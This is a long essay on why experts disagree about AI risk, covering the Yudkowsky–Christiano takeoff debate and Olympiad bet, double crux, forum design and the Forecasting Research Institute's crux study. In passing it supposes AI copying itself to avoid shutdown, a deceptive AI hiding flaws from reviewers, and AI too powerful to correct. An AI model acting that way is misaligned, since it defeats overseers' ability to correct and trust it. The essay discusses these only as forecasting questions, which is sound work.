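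Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff. He thought nobody yet knew how to build a generally intelligent machine, and that once somebody figured it out, the machine would surprise the world and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy it. He cited the evolution of humans from earlier hominids as a case where ability rose sharply after passing some threshold. Christiano asked why an AI civilization working alone would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal, but Yudkowsky did not give him a model that answered this.

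One reader thought the two had talked past each other, with Christiano arguing for continuous change and Yudkowsky for sudden events as if each ruled out the other. Water heats up continuously but still starts to boil at a definite point. The reader sketched an equation in which people improve AI at a constant rate and AI improves itself in proportion to its quality. Progress is then linear at first and later becomes exponential, without a jump. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and said his not bringing it up was mostly a failure of communication. But he did not think it weakened his position, since he already used more elaborate models with the same feature. His dispute with Yudkowsky was about how fast the change would be.

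### The search for a prediction they disagreed on

Christiano hoped that forecasts could settle a disagreement with Yudkowsky that argument had not. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He said he would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts were about as good as his own where they differed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to agree on anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thinks most of the near future is unpredictable, so he was reluctant to give confident forecasts. He would not have been surprised if the final stage had begun in 2022 and ended by 2024, but he did not predict that it would. He offered one guess, that a model of GPT-3's size should be able to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker once someone found the right way to train it. He could not say when that would happen, and Christiano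 did not find the guess surprising.

Yudkowsky also suggested three developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but he expected it so close to the decisive period that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, when the winnings would be of little use.

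Some readers blamed Yudkowsky for being unwilling to bet. Others replied that he had never claimed to know how AI would develop from year to year, so he had no predictions to bet on. Both descriptions fit the logs. Either way, an event can't be evidence for one theory over another if both give it the same probability. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories differ most about what happens during takeoff, when it may be too late to act on the answer.

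### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one event on which their forecasts differed, an AI becoming able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded their probabilities that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

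They staked "epistemic credit" rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favor, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano first wrote that if an AI won gold, observers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. When a reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied carefully, Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

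Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal might change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second slightly more than doubles them. Christiano would need about five independent results as strong as this one, all in Yudkowsky's favor, to move from 30% to above 95% on hard takeoff. The gold medal question took almost four years to settle. Christiano wrote that they had been unable to find other clean disagreements that would resolve "before the end of days".

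Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached an unofficial gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Readers had been following the bet through *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, where Christiano had clarified the terms. Yudkowsky won the bet, and a reader later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

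The result is only limited evidence about takeoff. Christiano had called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He had also warned that a gold medal depends partly on luck, because an AI had several chances and might get an easy set of problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five problems that the models solved in 2025 were easy to medium and required no new abilities, while the sixth was much harder. The models' failure on the sixth fits Christiano's other forecast, which gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

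Many onlookers had also been closer to the truth than either man. Soon after the Manifold market opened, one reader who thought its price was too high bet it down from 58% to 40%. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano said at the time that this made him uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. Yudkowsky got the credit, although he had been willing to put the probability of the event as low as 16%.

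Christiano's confirmation settled the bet, but it is unclear whether the result changed either man's mind about any broader question. Neither seems to have published a revised estimate of hard takeoff in response, though Christiano had written in advance what his might be.

### The work of stating the other side's view

Some of MIRI's critics did not know what they were disagreeing with. In 2019 Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, including Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. Shah still gave a 10% chance that AI systems would not be safe without extra intervention.

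Shah was optimistic because he expected gradual progress, in which AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and people would learn from the small failures. If AI went suddenly from twice human ability to ten thousand times, he would be worried too. He knew that MIRI expected a fast takeoff but did not clearly understand why, and he expected that hearing its reasons would move him toward its view. Gleave was bothered that he did not know why other people had reached different conclusions. Christiano said that even people who had tried hard to understand MIRI had mostly failed, and that those who did understand one side usually could not connect it to the other. Hanson complained that he had published criticisms for years and received little reply, while MIRI's side hurried to answer offhand remarks by more famous people.

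Shah had a chance to hear MIRI's reasons in the last of the 2021 conversations. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) begins with summaries of the earlier debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and comments on those summaries. Shah wrote one of the summaries. Although he is a careful specialist and had the full debate to read, he needed to revise his summary before publishing it in a newsletter for alignment researchers.

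In 2022 Christiano wrote a long response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He began with 19 points of agreement, partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine, and then set out his disagreements. One point of agreement was that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted the risk. In the discussion he estimated the chance of losing control of the future through misaligned AI at about 20%, and contrasted this with 99.99%. So two people can agree on 19 points, many of them directly relevant to how urgent the problem is, and still reach very different conclusions.

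Christiano's list helped other people more than it helped him and Yudkowsky converge. One reader had guessed that Christiano's figure was between 30% and 90%, and was relieved to see 20%. Another had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private. Several people answered that he had been condescending to those who asked questions, and one said that the forum held critics of prominent members to a higher standard than their supporters. If they are right, people may have kept some of the best restatements of the dispute to themselves.

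### One claim, restated and corrected

Seth Herd (2024), who also works on alignment, later tried to explain MIRI to its critics in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*. He reduces MIRI's argument to three steps: people will build AI that is better than humans and pursues goals on its own, its goals will not match human goals closely enough, and disaster will follow. He says this argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff or the method of takeover. He then lists the cruxes he found by reading old discussions.

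He took a surprisingly long time to notice the first. MIRI's pessimism rests partly on the belief that people and institutions make foolish mistakes, especially when they compete, so they could fail even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. An earlier critic had missed the same premise when he protested that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core thought it impossible to align AI built with current methods. Others replied that Yudkowsky had not called it impossible but thought it almost certainly wouldn't happen, because people are bad at such things.

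Another of Herd's cruxes is what people could learn from an AI before it becomes too powerful to correct. Herd argued that developers will train early human-level AI to follow instructions rather than try to give it the values of all humanity. They could then correct it, and it could help them improve its alignment as they made it more intelligent.

A commenter asked how an AI could really help with problems as hard as inventing language before anyone has a language, unless the process that produced it was also about to produce a much smarter AI. Herd took this as a question about whether an AI would understand language, and answered that language models learn it early in training. He added that developers could pause a slowly improving AI and adjust it, like a therapist with a cooperative patient whose brain the therapist can also alter.

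The commenter replied that they had misunderstood each other, and separated two objections. The first was that Herd had solved the wrong problem, because specifying humanity's values had never been the hardest part for MIRI. In 2004 Yudkowsky had already written that the hard part was designing a framework for an AI's goals that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species, and that choosing something nice for the AI to do was easier. The second objection was that by the time an AI can really help with alignment, it must already be about as creative as humanity. Whatever made it that creative is then already at work, is probably fast, and may be almost impossible to separate from simply running the AI.

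Herd then clarified that the AI would have the fixed goal of following a person's instructions, so the person could keep changing their mind about what it should do. They could also ask it whether that goal would survive the next round of learning, and use its help to keep it aligned at each new level of ability. He agreed that none of this would work in a very fast takeoff, but he expected a slow one because he thought AI based on neural networks would improve gradually.

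Two rounds of correction narrowed a vague disagreement about whether AI can help align itself to whether there will be a period when AI is able enough to help and still slow enough to control. Herd had written that takeoff speed makes no difference to MIRI's argument, but his own answer to that argument depends on takeoff speed. The dispute therefore returns to what Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating in 2021. Neither Herd nor the commenter reported changing their mind about AI, but both wanted to continue by phone.

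Another commenter who replied to Herd had a different explanation for the distance between MIRI and everyone else. The commenter suggested that many alignment researchers would give a probability above 80% to some or most of MIRI's claims about how a powerful AI must think, but that MIRI's leaders give more than 95% to every one of them. If the argument needs five independent claims, someone who gives each of them 80% should give all five together about 33%, while someone who gives each 95% should give them about 77%. The two people would agree that every claim is probably true but disagree about whether the conclusion is. They could spend many hours discussing any one claim without finding much to argue about.

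### Whether arguments move bystanders

A small study by Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, offers some evidence on Soares's view that arguments persuade bystanders better than opponents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is based on an evening event at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

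About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of an AI catastrophe, on the assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

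| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before.

The pattern fits what Soares said, but the study has no comparison group and did not check whether the changes lasted. People who had just listened to a speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The study's likelihood ratios also sound more decisive than they are. The ratio for people who knew a little is 512 to 1, because nine of them moved, all upward, and the chance of nine fair coins all landing heads is 1 in 512. This ratio compares chance with the hypothesis that everyone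 who moves will move up, which was chosen to fit the result. It is good evidence that the changes were not random, but it cannot show whether good arguments, a persuasive speaker or politeness caused them.

The ten audience members who described themselves as experts were also not opponents of the kind Soares had in mind. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relation to how familiar they were with the subject, so the experts did not arrive as a skeptical group. Only two of them changed their estimates. The study suggests that newcomers change their estimates more than people who already know the arguments, but it cannot show how Christiano or another long-standing critic would have reacted.

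Persuading bystanders may not bring a group closer to agreement either. The event raised the average level of concern, but afterward people who were more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates than newcomers, which had not been the case before.

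## Rules for conversation: the Ideological Turing Test, double crux and forum design

Soares varied the setting of his conversations, from live debate to slow written exchanges, and found that this made little difference. Others have tried to change what participants do. In an Ideological Turing Test, someone has to argue for an opponent's view well enough to pass as a believer. In double crux, two people look for a claim that could change both their minds instead of defending their conclusions. LessWrong has also changed how its users vote on comments and talk to each other.

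### The Ideological Turing Test

In an ordinary Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, adapted the idea to politics on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. To test this, Caplan proposed to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers judging. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

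A judge who cannot tell the six apart has a one in six chance of picking the impostor. If 60 judges all guessed, about 10 would pick Caplan, and any number from about 5 to 15 would be unsurprising. If 40 picked him, he would clearly have failed. The votes against the five real liberals show how well the judges recognize their own side. Without those votes, it would be hard to compare Caplan's score with Krugman's, because Krugman would face different judges, who might be easier to fool.

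The judges must also not know who the impostor is. The libertarian Ilya Somin tried writing as a liberal for readers who already knew his politics. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. He pointed out that this was not a true Turing test, because his readers were on their guard. He also blamed the result on how little aggressive rhetoric he had used. If he was right about the rhetoric, the judges were partly rating his tone, which is a poor guide to whether he understood the arguments. One of Caplan's readers similarly worried that people naturally sound unconvinced when they argue for something they don't believe.

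A version for AI safety might put one of MIRI's critics among five people who share MIRI's view. Hiding the participants' identities from the judges would be hard, since the field is small and many of its members know each other's writing. The test might also be easier for one side. Another of Caplan's readers suggested that minorities have an advantage because they grow up surrounded by the majority's views. As an American Jew, he was sure he could pass as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pass as Jews. People who worry about AI catastrophe may have a similar advantage over other AI researchers. Most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so many of them would probably fail a test on the standard argument for worry. Failing would show that they had not studied the argument, which could still be wrong.

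Caplan thinks the test can also help show who is right. He considers a position less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who can explain it accepts it. This is weak evidence in AI safety, because people who find an argument convincing also spend more time learning it. When people on both sides can explain the other's position and still reject it, Caplan's criterion counts against both positions.

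A simpler version has no impostor. A reader of a follow-up post on Econlib (2011) described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker stated a position, and the opponent then had to restate it to the speaker's satisfaction. The speaker can correct mistakes at once, though a polite one may accept a poor summary. Such corrections seem worth the time, since even Shah had to revise his summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, however, participants summarized their opponents' views well and still did not converge.

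### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien observes that people who argue to win have a reason to hide what their beliefs depend on. They may list eleven reasons when only one is important to them, and the opponent then wastes time refuting the other ten. Two people who both want the truth can avoid this by telling each other which reasons matter.

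When two people disagree about a statement A, they look for a second statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. Sabien teaches this in five steps, which an invented example can show.

The first step is to find a disagreement. Carla thinks alignment research can wait until AI systems are more capable, and David thinks it can't.

The second step is to make the disagreement concrete, if possible by turning it into a choice between actions. Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, then discovered they meant anything from 20% to 80%. Carla and David might likewise mean different things by "more capable". They settle on the question of whether a foundation with $10 million for alignment research should spend it this year or keep it until AI can do such research without human direction.

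In the third step, each of them writes down what would change their mind, and they compare lists. Carla would spend the money now if she thought results from today's models would carry over to much more capable ones. David would wait if he thought people could become good alignment researchers in a few months, because he wants the money mainly for training them. He also doubts that people could tell whether an AI's research was any good. Carla hadn't listed this, but she realizes her plan depends on people being able to tell. Their candidate for B is now that experienced reviewers can spot the flaws in alignment research done by AI. Carla thinks this is probably true, and David thinks it is probably false.

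In the fourth step, both imagine learning that they were wrong about B, and check whether they would change their minds. Carla imagines reviewers missing most of the flaws, and finds that she would want the foundation to spend the money now on better ways of checking. David imagines reviewers catching nearly all of them, but he still has a reservation, because an honest AI's mistakes may be much easier to find than flaws that a deceptive AI has hidden.

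The fifth step is to repeat the process. Carla and David change B to the claim that reviewers can spot flaws that an AI has deliberately hidden. To test this, they would tell an AI model to hide one serious error in each of 50 research reports, mix these with 50 sound reports, and give them all to reviewers. Carla and David will treat B as true if the reviewers catch at least 45 of the errors and as false if the reviewers catch 25 or fewer. Any result in between will leave the question open. The reviewers may reject no more than five sound reports, because without this limit they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

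Sabien would count this as a success even though nobody has run the test. Carla and David still disagree about the money, but they accept the same if-then statements about it.

### When each crux moves only one person

Most pairs will not find a shared crux as easily as Carla and David did. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that Carla initially thinks it 80% likely that the foundation should wait, and David 28%. The table shows how likely each would think this after learning whether a claim was true.

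| Claim | Carla, if true | Carla, if false | David, if true | David, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from today's models will not carry over | 90% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Training a good alignment researcher takes about five years | 80% | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| Reviewers can spot deliberately hidden flaws | 90% | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The first claim is a crux only for Carla. The second is a crux for David but not for Carla, who expects AI to do the work. If they had stopped after comparing their first lists, they would have found no shared crux. Research on the first claim might still bring them closer, but only if it went against Carla, who would then drop to 20%, close to David's 25%. If it went in her favor, she would be at 90% and David at 30%, further apart than when they began.

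The third claim is a double crux. Either test result would shrink the gap between their probabilities from 52 percentage points to 10, and they would then agree about what the foundation should do.

Some beliefs have no crux. If someone has six reasons for a belief and any three would be enough, they can give up three and keep the belief. An opponent who refutes one reason will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the person is not listening. Someone who expects catastrophe for many partly independent reasons could be in this position.

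Participants can also look for a crux in the wrong place. A commenter on Sabien's chapter described discussions with people who practiced double crux. Nobody knew the subject, which the commenter compared to judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The participants searched their own minds for a testable belief when they should have opened a textbook or asked a specialist.

In AI safety, the more common problem is probably that the answer can't be looked up. Herd and his critic narrowed their dispute much as double crux recommends, but they ended with a question about a stage of AI development that nobody can observe yet. Carla and David's test has a milder version of this problem. If the reviewers did well, David could still say that a much more capable AI would hide its errors better. He ought to raise this objection before the test, because if it would stop him from changing his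 mind, B is not a crux for him.

### What is known about whether double crux works

Sabien describes double crux as tentative, with "some preliminary success" but no formal study at the time of writing. CFAR claims that even clumsy attempts seem to help people understand each other and reduce conflict. This claim comes from the people who developed and taught the method, and their students had chosen to attend a workshop on reasoning. CFAR's first prerequisite is epistemic humility, the readiness to consider that one might be wrong. People with that humility would probably disagree more productively than most under any method.

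The psychological research that Sabien cites supports one ingredient of double crux, asking people to stop trying to win. According to his summary of a 2007 paper by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues on partisan disputes, people are more open to unwelcome information when they see success as thinking objectively rather than as defending their position. This finding doesn't show that people also need to look for cruxes.

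A fair trial would separate the effect of double crux from the effect of friendly discussion. Researchers could randomly assign pairs who disagree either to double crux or to an equally long, friendly discussion without it. They would record each person's probabilities before and after, and include some questions that resolve within a year to check accuracy, since two people can converge on a wrong answer. If both groups converged equally and became equally accurate, any benefit would come from the friendly discussion rather than from double crux.

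### Why some researchers stayed off the forums

Double crux needs two willing people, while a public forum can in principle bring many researchers into the same argument. Some researchers avoid forums, however, and complaints about this go back to at least July 2019, when *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* reported that the vast majority of the many alignment researchers at a retreat wrote little or nothing on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. The post suggested reasons including harsh criticism, downvotes, slow replies and the fear of leaving a public record of being wrong, but these were guesses made without asking the researchers.

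Shah replied that his own main reason was that most of the audience held assumptions he did not share. He called these "viewpoint X", after first describing them loosely as MIRI's viewpoint. People with viewpoint X tend to focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes by desirability. They also prefer exact solutions to ones that tolerate errors, and expect every idea to connect by logical steps to a full solution of AI safety. Shah did not reject all of this, but he expected that criticism from such people would often be useless to him and that he would feel obliged to answer it anyway.

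Shah gave some evidence that viewpoint X was dominant. He had written a series of posts in which the first two chapters were meant to lead people with viewpoint X toward the view he wanted to get across in the third. The third chapter got fewer upvotes. He also looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classed every one as coming from viewpoint X. This was a quick count of posts on the forum in 2019, and he admitted that he had not defined the category precisely. Another researcher, who mostly stayed away from the forum, had a similar impression from its list of members. That researcher also disliked how karma, the score that users earn from votes, pulled their own motivation and research taste toward those of the average LessWrong reader.

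The post's author asked whether it would help to recruit more researchers with other viewpoints. Shah said it would make him more likely to take part, but he did not know if it was a good idea overall. He was less hopeful about asking the existing audience to take other views more seriously, because he expected people who tried to explain his view to get it wrong at first. He was already discussing his ideas elsewhere with people who understood them. The author replied that students and independent researchers could not learn from those conversations because they could not hear them.

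Other replies suggested that viewpoints were only part of the problem. Several people said a good comment takes too long to write, and in conversation they could guess and be vague without looking foolish. Defenders of writing answered that it reaches more people, stays searchable and gives the writer time to notice mistakes. One thought it was easier to find the root of a disagreement online, because people can keep changing the subject in person.

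Shah and another researcher moved one dispute from the comments to a private chat, and Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster. He attributed this mostly to immediate replies, and partly to privacy and short messages, which let him justify only the claims that his partner disputed. But he doubted that even he would understand the chat two months later, and publishing a summary so that others could benefit took extra work.

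### Separate votes for quality and agreement

On LessWrong, comments with more karma are easier to find, and authors with more karma have stronger votes. If readers upvote whatever they believe, they push good arguments for unpopular views out of sight. By June 2022 LessWrong had therefore added a second vote to comments, which readers use to show whether they agree. To let people separate agreeing with a claim from valuing the contribution, Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting*, proposed the same system for the Effective Altruism Forum, which later adopted it. Agreement votes do not affect karma or visibility, so a comment can have high karma and a very negative agreement score. Such a comment is often worth reading, because people valued it even though they disagreed with it.

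LessWrong's developers had tried the system on more than 15 threads and had the impression that it worked as they hoped. Users were divided, and Reinstein listed visual confusion and mental effort among their main criticisms. Some users liked being able to reward a good argument they disagreed with. One said that a negative agreement score hurt more than an ordinary downvote and made them want to leave. The scores can also mislead because some users' votes count for more than others', and one comment reached −10 on agreement after a single vote.

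These reactions cannot show whether the second vote kept more dissenters on the site. Testing that would require tracking people whose comments often get negative agreement scores and comparing how long they keep posting with how long similar users kept posting before the change. The second vote also does little about the imbalance that Shah described. If most readers hold viewpoint X, they may honestly judge posts from that viewpoint to be more valuable as well as more accurate.

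Reactions are short labels that readers can attach to a comment, and they are meant to make replying easier. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* suggested letting people answer a comment with a couple of clicks, so that a critic would not feel ignored and the person criticized would not have to write a full reply. LessWrong later added reactions, which people can use to acknowledge a criticism but not to explain why they reject it.

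### Published dialogues

The same post proposed a tool for live conversations that the participants could publish afterward. Readers would vote on each conversation as a whole, and the votes would go equally to both participants. LessWrong eventually built something similar. The MIRI conversations of 2021 had inspired the site's team, but copying them into LessWrong's editor had been laborious. *New LW Feature "Debates"* announced a way to hold such debates on the site itself, where readers could comment on individual replies.

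By October 2023 the team had also introduced dialogues, described in *Announcing Dialogues*. A few invited people write in a shared document and can see each other's text as they type, so one can start drafting a reply before another has finished. They can publish after three or four substantial exchanges and continue later. Edits to another participant's words appear as suggestions, which that participant can refuse. The team hoped people would find it easier to explain themselves to one particular person than to an unknown audience, while others could still read the result. Dialogues keep the immediate replies that Shah valued most, but participants lose privacy if they publish.

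The team had run only about 10 dialogues when it made the announcement. It soon added a matching page, described in *New LessWrong feature*, where users could privately mark people they would like to talk to. The site revealed marks only when they were mutual. The page also showed users how often they had agreed or disagreed with the people whose writing they upvoted most. This could help someone find an opponent, but the list started from writers the user already liked, so it was less likely to include people from a camp the user avoided.

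The only available figure on take-up is second-hand and discouraging. According to the prediction market question *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how*, only 20% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they knew how to start a dialogue, even though the team had promoted the feature heavily. Published dialogues could still help many people who never start one, but measuring that would mean asking readers for their opinions before and after reading.

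## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that resembled double crux on a larger scale. It paid 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes. It recorded their probabilities before and after, and calculated how much each crux could be expected to narrow their disagreement.

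The project was an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile papers. Researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would change each side's views. Scientists have applied the method to various disputes, and *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a case in which AI helped. Collaborators usually run an experiment, but the Institute's participants disagreed about what AI will do by 2100, so they could only look for earlier events that would change their minds.

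### The 2022 tournament

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Institute, describes four stages of discussion. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade others.

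The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some readers blamed the tournament for the lack of movement in participants' views. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly met the arguments about AI and extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another recalled that team discussions had dwindled. If these critics were right, better-chosen participants with more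 time for a single question should have moved closer to agreement.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up study, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with eleven "skeptical" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers, or generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the Institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. It recruited them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then through a wider search.

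The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is much narrower than Ord's, and excludes a world in which AI rules over a billion comfortable humans.

Participants argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then suggest cruxes. Moderators from the Institute led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum exchanges became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts.

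The participants and the Institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The Institute turned 33 of these into precise questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each. It also asked four questions that participants were to spend about an hour on. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

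The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. If those medians are typical, the whole group spent roughly 1,200 hours, about six times Soares's estimate for his conversations with five critics of MIRI.

### How far the forecasts moved

The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had started:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
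|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried skeptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The small changes in the medians are also weak evidence about how much discussion can shift forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so for a reason unrelated to the skeptics. After GPT-4 came out shortly before the study began, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered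 them, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved toward the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: that the two groups had not engaged properly with each other, that they expected different things of AI by 2030, that they expected different things of it in the longer run, and that their worldviews differed on much more than AI.

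### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the study, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. The skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group was worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the incentives that make AI developers careless.

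In the body of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that poor engagement does not explain the gap, but in the conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the researchers judged the resemblance themselves instead of using blind judges, as an Ideological Turing Test does, and they did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants complained in comments that it had not. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned participants.

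The skeptics' summary of the concerned view also had a serious gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the summary contained nothing like the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Several concerned participants built their whole estimate on that claim. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that the skeptics gave 0.12% because nobody had explained the case for worry to them, since they had spent a median of 80 hours on it.

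### How to measure a crux

A crux can be an event so unlikely that nobody would plan research around it. To find cruxes that would matter on average, the Institute used two measures that weight the size of each change of mind by its probability. Value of information is how much one person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Value of discrimination is how much closer to agreement two people can expect to come once they both know the answer.

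Let U be the main event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be the event described in the crux. A person who gives U the probability p is uncertain about it by the amount

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. The value of information is the person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know whether C happened:

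VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))].

With logarithms to base 10, this formula reproduces the figures in the study. In one of its examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. These three numbers fix a fourth. By the law of total probability, her present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

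20% = 35% × 28% + 65% × x, so x is about 15.7%.

Alice's forecast must therefore fall to 15.7% if AI does not show these abilities. The Institute asked participants only for their forecast if the crux happened, and used this rule throughout to calculate their forecast if it did not.

Alice's uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would be 0.2575 at 28% and 0.1888 at 15.7%, which average 0.2128 when weighted by her 35% and 65%. The value of information is the drop from 0.2173 to 0.2128, or about 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the Institute divided it by the highest value any question could have for her. This maximum is 0.2173, because a perfect oracle would remove all of her uncertainty. The crux is worth about 2% of the maximum, which may seem low given that 28% and 15.7% look quite far apart, but it was a good crux by the study's standards.

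The Institute used logarithms because so many of the forecasts were close to zero. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is smaller in percentage points than a move from 15% to 18%, but it doubles the estimate, and logarithms give such changes more weight.

### What would change each group's mind

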